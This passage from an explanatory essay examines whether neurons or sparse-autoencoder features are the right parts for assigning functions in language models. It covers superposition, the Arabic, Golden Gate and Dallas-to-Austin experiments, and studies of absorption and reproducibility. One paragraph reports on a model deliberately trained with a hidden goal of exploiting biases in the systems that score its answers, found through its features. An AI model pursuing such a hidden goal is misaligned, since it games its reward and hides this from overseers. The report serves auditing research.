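The two neurons alone give no reason to prefer the second splitting. But suppose the next layer consists of unit A, with weights (½, ½), and unit B, with weights (½, −½). Unit A computes ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and unit B computes ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1. These are the amounts in the second splitting. The table shows what happens if a researcher increases one component by 1.

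| Component increased | New vector | Unit A reads | Unit B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| First neuron, (1, 0) | (5, 2) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Second neuron, (0, 1) | (4, 3) | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Each neuron affects both units, but the pattern (1, 1) affects only unit A and the pattern (1, −1) affects only unit B. So relative to what this layer does, the patterns have distinguishing functions and the neurons don't.

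Fodor and McLaughlin could correctly reply that the neurons hold 4 and 2, and that no neurons hold 3(1, 1), which is the pattern (3, 3). That pattern doesn't occur here, so it has no effects. But the average of the two activations is a real quantity, and unit A responds only to that. A reads 3 whether the neurons hold 4 and 2, 5 and 1, or 3 and 3. Similarly, the overload alarm in a lift responds to the passengers' total weight, however it is divided among them, even though the total isn't an extra passenger. So how far the vector extends in the direction (1, 1) has a function, even though the neurons hold no separate copy of the component.

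This gives Smolensky's side a reply to the first objection, but only a partial reply to the objection about splitting. If A were the only unit in the next layer, its reading would fit infinitely many splittings. For example, (4, 2) is also 3(2, 0) − 2(1, −1), where the first component again has the amount A reads. But the amount of (1, −1) is now −2, where before it was 1. So even the amount of a component in a vector can depend on which other components are on the list. This matters when two learned dictionaries disagree.

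Units A and B together do single out one pair of components, but a third unit, C, with weights (1, 0), would read the first neuron's 4. C can then be described as adding the 3 and the 1 of the second splitting, or A as averaging the 4 and the 2 of the first. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing else in the example decides between them. If more units read a layer in different directions than the layer has dimensions, no list of linearly independent components can match the units one to one. Cummins allowed for several correct analyses of the same capacity, and this would be an example. A researcher can still be wrong about which splittings fit, since most pairs of directions match none of the three units.

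### What each dimension stands for

Agreeing on the components leaves open what they mean. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space whose dimensions are the activations of neurons, with similar concepts close together. Orange, for instance, would lie between red and yellow. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what makes a dimension stand for one thing rather than another. Suppose that (4, 2) means "quite sweet and slightly sour" in one person's brain and "quite bright and slightly red" in another's. The two people would be thinking different things even though the numbers are the same. Saying that the first dimension stands for sweetness in one brain and brightness in the other doesn't explain what gives it that meaning.

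The next layer's weights aren't enough to answer this, because unit A calculates the same average whether the numbers come from a tongue or an eye. One would have to trace the connections back to the senses or forward to behaviour, and people could still disagree about which of these determines the meaning, as they do about whether the frog detects flies or black dots.

Churchland later answered that we should compare the distances between points instead of matching the dimensions. If orange lies between red and yellow in both brains, it doesn't matter which neurons are involved. This is a sensible way to compare two spaces already known to represent colours, but a space of tastes could happen to have the same distances as a space of colours. Distances may also vary between networks that have learned the same task. Tetzlaff cites a 1991 study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, who trained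 networks of different sizes on strings from a simple grammar. In the small networks, strings with similar structures had nearby vectors, but the correspondence weakened as the networks grew.

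## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Smolensky kept patterns distinct by giving a layer at least as many neurons as patterns to store. A network can exceed that limit through superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, but it will then make occasional errors. If language models do this, their neurons may be the wrong parts to label, and researchers need another way to find the directions that represent features. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder.

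### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and that the network has to keep track of whether a text contains Arabic script, a DNA sequence or a recipe. Two directions at right angles would leave no room for a third. But the network can use three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

Arabic = (1, 0)

DNA = (−0.5, 0.87)

Recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

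Multiplying the first two directions entry by entry and adding the results gives their overlap, 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The other two pairs have the same overlap, whereas directions at right angles would have an overlap of 0. The next layer can read each feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| What the text contains | Activation vector | Arabic reading | DNA reading | Recipe reading |
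|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arabic and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is active and wrong when two or three are. If each feature is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of texts. A network that stored two features at right angles would miss the third in 1% of texts, over thirty times as often. But if each feature were active in half of all texts, two or more would be active together in half of them.

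In this example, each direction has a simple label, but neither neuron does. The first neuron's activation is 1 for Arabic and −0.5 for DNA or a recipe, and the second neuron's activation is positive for DNA and negative for recipes. When there are more features than neurons, some neuron must help store more than one feature, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. If two neurons store only the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons are polysemantic, but the patterns are orthogonal. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason why polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must predict the next word after four equally common kinds of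 text, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is on for one kind only, the network gets that kind right and has to guess among three words for the rest. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the network always has to guess between two words. The average cross-entropy loss, the loss language models normally use, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 in the first case and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the second, so the loss is lower when the neuron has two meanings.

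In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer neurons and then recover the list. When many features were active at once, a network with two neurons stored only the two most important of five features. When features were rarely active, networks stored more of them, and five equally important features formed the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks without the step that turns negative numbers into zero never stored the extra features. The overlaps between features also made the networks more than three times as vulnerable to small changes in the input designed to cause mistakes. The researchers chose the features themselves, so they knew the right answer. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very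 unclear what carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It goes through the following steps:

1. The language model reads some text, and the researchers record the activation vector x of one layer at each token.
2. The autoencoder calculates an activation fᵢ for each of its m features, in the same way as a neuron that turns negative sums into zero.
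3. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ of length 1. The autoencoder adds up the directions in proportion to the activations, together with a constant vector b, to get an approximate copy of x:

   x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

4. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to lower the loss, averaged over a great many vectors:

   L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second part is a penalty for activating features, and λ sets its size. The final list of directions is called the dictionary.

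The three directions above add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) equals both 1 × Arabic and 2 × Arabic + 1 × DNA + 1 × recipe. Both sums reproduce the vector exactly, but their activations add up to 1 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, so the loss is lower when the autoencoder uses Arabic alone. Fodor and McLaughlin objected to Smolensky that a vector can be split in many ways, and the penalty is a rule for choosing among them. The penalty also distorts the result slightly, since the loss for this vector is lowest when the Arabic activation is 0.95. Reducing the activation from 1 to 0.95 lowers the penalty more than it raises the error.

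The autoencoder's loss does not depend on what the language model does with x. Training keeps a direction because it helps the autoencoder reconstruct activation vectors using only a few directions at a time. On the selected-effect account, that would give the direction a function in the autoencoder, not in the language model. To show that the direction has a causal-role function in the language model, researchers have to change the activation along it and observe the effects in later layers. Bricken and colleagues point out that this is a fair test because the autoencoder was not trained on those effects.

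### The Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the model's activations, the model predicted Arabic characters less well. When they held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the output shifted to Arabic script. The feature is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a substantial weight in its direction. The neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This fits superposition, because a text is rarely in two languages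 at once, so features for different languages can share a neuron with little interference.

The researchers also trained a second language model from a different random starting point. Its dictionary contained a similar Arabic feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's. In another test, they shuffled the original model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Most of the features they could interpret responded to a single token. So the Arabic feature depends on what the language model learned, not only on patterns in the text.

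This is good evidence that the feature has a function, but other features also respond to Arabic script. The Arabic feature often doesn't respond to "al-", the Arabic for "the", but a different feature does. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and one feature responds to the first half while the main feature responds to the second. If each feature is described as "responds to Arabic script", they are near-duplicates. More precise descriptions might give each its own function, but that would need a separate test.

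Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to test, but typical features also did well. The blinded rater gave the median feature 12 out of 14 and this model's median neuron 0. In another test, the language model Claude used each label to predict which words the feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

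Together, the 4,096 features account for most of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copies did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as setting all the activations to zero. With 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5%. These figures measure the features as a set, and an autoencoder can copy activations well using features that nobody understands.

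### The Golden Gate Bridge

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on more than a tiny model. The researchers trained them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

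Essentially all of one feature's strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activated on descriptions of the bridge in other languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

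This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, and that the effect is related to the bridge. But no ordinary text makes Claude write that it is a bridge. Wimsatt warned against assuming that a part's function is whatever the system does when someone stimulates it, and an activation ten times the normal maximum is an extreme stimulus.

Another feature in the same model provides better evidence. It responds to mistakes in code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. These opposite effects both fit the text that normally activates the feature.

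These features were also hard to find by looking at neurons. For 82% of the features in a sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, and concluded that the model probably contains many more features. This assumes that whatever a model knows has its own feature. They also mention that a model could instead pick out New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State.

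### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which aren't explained by knowing what each feature responds to and what happens when someone turns it up. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. It learns to reproduce what the model's MLP layers compute, using features in place of neurons, whereas an autoencoder copies activations. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph how strongly each feature raised or lowered others. They grouped features with related labels by hand.

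The first example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features for saying "Austin".

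The researchers then tested the longer route in the original model:

| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

These results are much more informative than a plain ablation. Removing a resistor made Gregory's radio howl, but nobody could learn from the howl what the resistor did. Here the researchers chose the labels and groups before they intervened, and when they replaced one state's features with another's, the model gave the new state's capital. That would be hard to explain unless the "Texas" features contributed the name of the state to the answer.

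Some of the agreement between the graphs and the experiments isn't evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they also hold some earlier layers at values that their graph already implies, which guarantees the predicted effects in those layers. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers. They also changed features in groups, so the experiment supports a function for the "Texas" group but leaves open whether each feature in it does something different.

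In a second example, the model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Many people would have expected a model that predicts one token at a time to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

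Others have found a very similar two-step route from city to capital in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* (2026) cites their results and tries to automate the grouping and labelling that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand, but it groups neurons rather than features. The intermediate step through Texas is therefore better supported than the claim that learned features are the right parts for describing it. Features also had no clear advantage over neurons in the verb-agreement experiment.

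*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, chose its directions differently. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the method identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words by measuring how much an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. The Anthropic paper argues that these concepts form a small, privileged set that the model can report and use for deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing happens separately. A collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication, on another model, of some of the findings.

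For questions about function, this is a better starting point than an autoencoder's loss because it selects directions by their effects in the language model itself. But it covers only one kind of effect. A direction that helps the model carry a 1 in a sum might have an important function even if the model couldn't report it.

### Weak activations and strong steering

Labels usually fit a feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. The token was Arabic script 98% of the time when the Arabic feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of the time when the feature was barely active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for tunnels, ferries and railways responds weakly to instructions about which holes to put machine parts through.

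Bricken and colleagues reply that strong activations matter more because they have larger effects on the output. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic of their one-layer model, where the next step multiplies each activation by fixed weights. In a larger model, later layers could amplify a small activation, so the claim is only a reasonable guess there. The mismatch could also mean that the learned direction is slightly off. If the true direction for Arabic is a few degrees away from the learned one, other texts will activate the feature a little.

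Steering doesn't always produce what the label suggests either. Lindsey and colleagues added features for the words "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the intended word in 70% of cases. One of the lines they print ends with "a timid hare". In the "grab it" poem, the same kind of change had an effect at the line break but not at the other tokens they tried. So the label "plans to say rabbit" is accurate for that feature at one point in the poem, and someone who tested it only elsewhere would have concluded that it did nothing.

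Some steering also works only when features are far more active than normal. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the researchers had to add the synonym features at a minimum of about four times their normal activation, and they used six times. The features came from an English prompt, but they also led the model to give a French synonym in French and a Chinese one in Chinese. Such high activation might have been necessary because the dictionary contained only some of the directions the model uses for this task, or because other parts of the model were still raising the probability of the opposite. Either way, the experiment shows the features' effect at six times their normal activation, and their contribution at normal activation may be smaller.

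### Partly random autoencoders

The most troubling evidence comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial 100-entry activation vectors by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors and set each one to have the right number of features, with roughly the right number active at a time.

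When all 3,200 directions were equally common, one kind of autoencoder found 99.9% of them. The other three found almost none (one found just 3), even though their copies of the vectors captured about 67% of the variation. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of real features, all four captured about 71% of the variation. The best found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. So an autoencoder can copy vectors fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

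Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different comparison for Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and others in which they fixed some components at random values or let them move only a limited distance from a random start. If the usual tests can detect whether an autoencoder has found real features, the partly random ones should score much worse.

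| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well the autoencoder copies activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict a feature's activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features detect a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well changing features edits one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results count against the tests, because a label can predict a feature's activations almost as well when the feature's direction is partly arbitrary, and even editing facts didn't distinguish the two kinds of dictionary. They don't show that trained features are no better than random ones, because the partly random autoencoders could still learn a great deal. In one version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Such a direction can still have a similarity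 of 0.6 to almost any other direction training might move it towards, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Bricken and colleagues had also used random weights as a control, but they randomized the language model, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder. The two results are compatible. The language model's training seems to matter a lot for whether features make sense, and the autoencoder's training seems to matter less than most people assumed. Repeating the Dallas experiment with partly random features would be useful. If swapping those features also changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the original result would be much weaker evidence for the particular features on the list.

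Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than alternatives in practical applications or failed to generalise from one task to another. However, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool and described a new variety.

### The loop counter and the knight

In 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questioned the theory behind much of this research. Smith accepted that networks often represent things by directions, but doubted the stronger claim that everything a network represents has its own direction and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand. Smith called this claim the strong feature hypothesis. Few researchers defended it explicitly, but Smith thought that some of their plans depended on it, such as making a model safe by listing all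 its features and checking that none was dangerous.

One of Smith's examples is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter goes up by one each time, and the program stops when the counter reaches ten. The counter has a clear role, but it may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a feature like this, researchers who collected the texts that activate it might see no pattern. They would have to know the procedure the feature belonged to before they could label it.

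Smith argues more broadly, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. While studying how small models handle grammar, Smith found features that marked whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most strongly, these features seemed to mark something narrower, but they still marked number in the sentences Smith was studying.

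Lindsey and colleagues later found an example of this. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements, company accounts and academic citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature does the same sum in all these texts, although someone who looked only at the texts would probably call it polysemantic.

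The result of a sum can also have more than one use. To work out (4 + 5) × 3, the model uses features for "4 + 5". By default these features push it towards answering "9", but here they also supply the 9 that it multiplies by 3. Whether they have one function or two depends on what "function" means, as with the hypothetical neuron for German text.

These examples count against labels based only on input and output, but not against the idea that features have functions, since the counter and the addition feature clearly do. Smith's other argument goes further, suggesting that a network can have knowledge that no part of it represents.

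The argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. Suppose a chess player knows where a knight can move because the rule is represented in the player's head. Something then has to read the rule and apply it. If that also requires a represented rule, the explanation never ends, so at some point a mechanism must behave correctly without one. A network might therefore move knights correctly because of many small processes acting together, with no "knight rule" feature.

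An adding machine is a simpler case. It gives the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and in that sense it follows the rule that order doesn't matter. But none of its components represents that rule, and an engineer couldn't remove the rule while leaving everything else the machine does unchanged. A complete dictionary of the machine's parts could therefore have no entry for the rule.

Smith applied this to the things safety researchers most want to find. A bacterium behaves roughly as if its goal were to leave as many descendants as possible, but nothing inside it represents that goal. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, and no single part of it has to contain the reasons. An AI system could similarly pursue a goal without having a feature for it. The missing London boroughs may be a milder case. Claude may be naming those boroughs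 without having a feature for each one, or the autoencoder may have been too small to find their features.

Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident and that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. Smith considered another regress the decisive objection. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

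That objection works against the view that a feature explains understanding by itself, but not against the claim that features have functions. To have a function, the "Texas" features need only respond to Dallas and help to produce "Austin", without understanding Texas, and researchers can explain both in terms of other features and weights. Smith's case against the strong hypothesis is convincing mainly because tacit knowledge gives a reason to doubt that *every* ability has its own feature. That argument is compatible with the existence of many features.

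### What features can be used for

The best way to defend features is to drop the claim that they are a complete list of a model's parts, and to argue instead that some of them have well-supported functions that researchers might never have thought to look for without a dictionary. The usual alternative is to guess that a model represents some property and train a classifier to detect it. That can work well for a property someone has already thought of. It would have helped less with the "rabbit" features, because someone would first have had to guess that the model chooses its rhyme at the line break.

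*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) bases a more ambitious defence on another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and it had to suggest what else to ask her. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active and led to a question about another symptom of pre-eclampsia. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model's main suggestion became a question about decreased appetite, which would point to a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder. The paper takes this as evidence of understanding, because the connections between the features match real connections between illnesses and symptoms. Even someone who rejects that conclusion can think that the pre-eclampsia features had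 a function in choosing the question.

Researchers can also use features to learn things about a model that its answers don't show. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that score models' answers. The features for those biases were active in every conversation the model had as an assistant, even when the biases had nothing to do with the subject. Such a finding is important to an auditor even if the dictionary of features is incomplete.

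An auditor who finds no dangerous features can conclude much less, and should be only slightly more confident that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They think it quite likely that their method would miss a computation that mattered for safety.

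## Different decompositions of the same network

Every claim about a part's function assumes a list of the system's parts. People generally agree on the parts of a bicycle. In a language model, however, two dictionaries learned from the same layer can contain different features and still reconstruct the layer's activations about equally well. This makes it unclear which features are parts of the model, and so which can have a function in it.

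Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives a simple example. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, each of which is red, blue or green and is a circle, a triangle or a square. We can describe these with six features, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". Smith points out that a large enough sparse autoencoder could learn the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

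### Six features or nine

One reason to expect this is the autoencoder's penalty for activating features. Suppose the six directions are at right angles to one another and have length 1, and the network represents a blue square by adding "blue" to "square". A dictionary of six needs both features at an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary of nine has a single direction of length 1 halfway between "blue" and "square", which needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the vector exactly, but the penalty is about 30% smaller with nine features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports that autoencoders learned such combined features in a similar example with five colours and three shapes.

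A larger dictionary can therefore be a worse description. Smith compares it to the numbering scheme of Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story, who gives every number its own name and can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

The list of nine can also be the right one. Both lists describe the same nine activation vectors, so the choice between them depends on what later layers respond to, as it did with the vector (4, 2). If one later unit responds to blue things of any shape and another to squares of any colour, then "blue" and "square" have distinguishing functions. But suppose the network processes European road signs, where a red triangle usually gives a warning, a red circle forbids something and a blue circle gives an instruction. Later units might then respond only to combinations, and it would be useful to list "blue circle" as a part.

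The lists also lead to different predictions. Suppose the training pictures included no green triangles. The list of six predicts that the vector for a green triangle is "green" plus "triangle", whereas the list of combinations has no entry for it. A researcher can test the prediction by showing the network a green triangle and checking the vector. If the prediction is right and the network handles the picture correctly, the list of six is the better account of how the network works, regardless of the autoencoder's loss.

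### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features instead, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a small "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to recognise and either description may be useful.

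They worried more about what they call absorption. The word "short" starts with S, so a tidy dictionary would activate two features for it, "short" and "starts with S". As with the blue square, the penalty is smaller if one feature activates instead of two. The autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive for that word.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this on purpose. They made artificial activation vectors from four directions at right angles to each other, the first active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the four were independent, an autoencoder with four features found all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that the second direction was active only when the first was. The autoencoder's first feature now stayed inactive whenever the second direction was active, and its second feature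 pointed along the sum of the two directions. The other two features were still correct. Because the researchers had chosen the directions themselves, this experiment had a right answer, and the autoencoder's first two features didn't match it.

They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S well, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But it was inactive on "short", which the model can spell, and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Removing it affected the model's answer far more than removing any other feature.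 When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of it, removing the rest made no significant difference.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested for it, including hundreds that other people had trained. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that activated fewer features at a time. None of the autoencoders for Gemma detected first letters as well as an ordinary classifier the researchers trained for that task.

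The label "starts with S" therefore credits one feature with a function that several features share, and the exceptions depend on what suits the autoencoder's training objective. A researcher who relied on a feature to detect deceptive text would have the same problem. The feature might be active in every example the researcher had checked but inactive for a common kind of deception that had its own feature.

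### Larger dictionaries and new random starts

If a dictionary is too small to be complete and a larger one combines features, perhaps no size is right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it divides into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

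To test whether a dictionary was complete, they added features to it from a larger one. The combined dictionary reconstructs activations better if an added feature carries new information, and worse if the feature overlaps with one already there, because the same information is then added twice. They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, and so were the next sizes up.

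Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, instead of on the model's activations. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four items on a list of 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the feature for rugby into items for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given a set of these items, a language model picked their source feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

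This is good evidence that many features in a large dictionary resemble "blue square" more than "blue". It isn't conclusive, because the smaller items accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The unexplained 45% may contain whatever is specific to Einstein, since Max Planck was also a famous German scientist and a model has to distinguish the two somehow to attribute relativity to Einstein. Dividing a direction into meaningful pieces also doesn't show that later layers use the pieces separately.

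Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an autoencoder learns the same features when its weights start at different random values. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and the weights that activate it both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

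When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one. One possible defence of the features is that the model has many true ones and each training run finds only some of them. This doesn't explain the result if all features are equally easy to find. If each had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others (0.58 to the eighth power). The defence works better if some true features are much harder to find than others. There is some evidence for this, because the features active most often tended to appear in all nine autoencoders and the rarest in only one, although many unshared features were also quite active.

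Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The second dictionary had no similar feature. An auditor who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss a feature that matters.

Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. Those with the penalty on total activation agreed more across random starts than a popular newer type, which instead keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with the penalty had found more than 90% of features in common. Longer training also increased agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give a general reason to expect differences between types. Each design assumes something about how a model encodes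 concepts, and this limits which concepts it can detect. The problem was still unresolved in October 2026. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights can't predict text, and no training process has strengthened any part of it. Its features therefore have no function in predicting text on either the causal-role or the selected-effect account. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for features in such networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

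They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using both the normal version of each model and versions with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word appeared. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

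In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored similarly, while the control was close to chance. In smaller models, the trained version did better. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weights experiment, which used a one-layer model.

A random network can have features with accurate labels partly because it can pass on structure that was already in its input, such as the fact that each word has its own vector. If a vector is the sum of directions a and b, multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, which is again a sum of two directions, though different ones. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make this structure more pronounced, and they leave open which effect matters more.

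In the later layers of trained models, features tended to respond to a variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract than a word. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, and a label for that kind of feature, such as "the word *often*", is easy to write and can easily score well.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for labels isn't enough to show that features have functions. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomizing part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. A score that stays the same when there are no functions to find can't be evidence that a feature has one, so researchers need to intervene on the feature to test whether it does. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and their results don't support that claim.

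### Eighty-five circuits for one task

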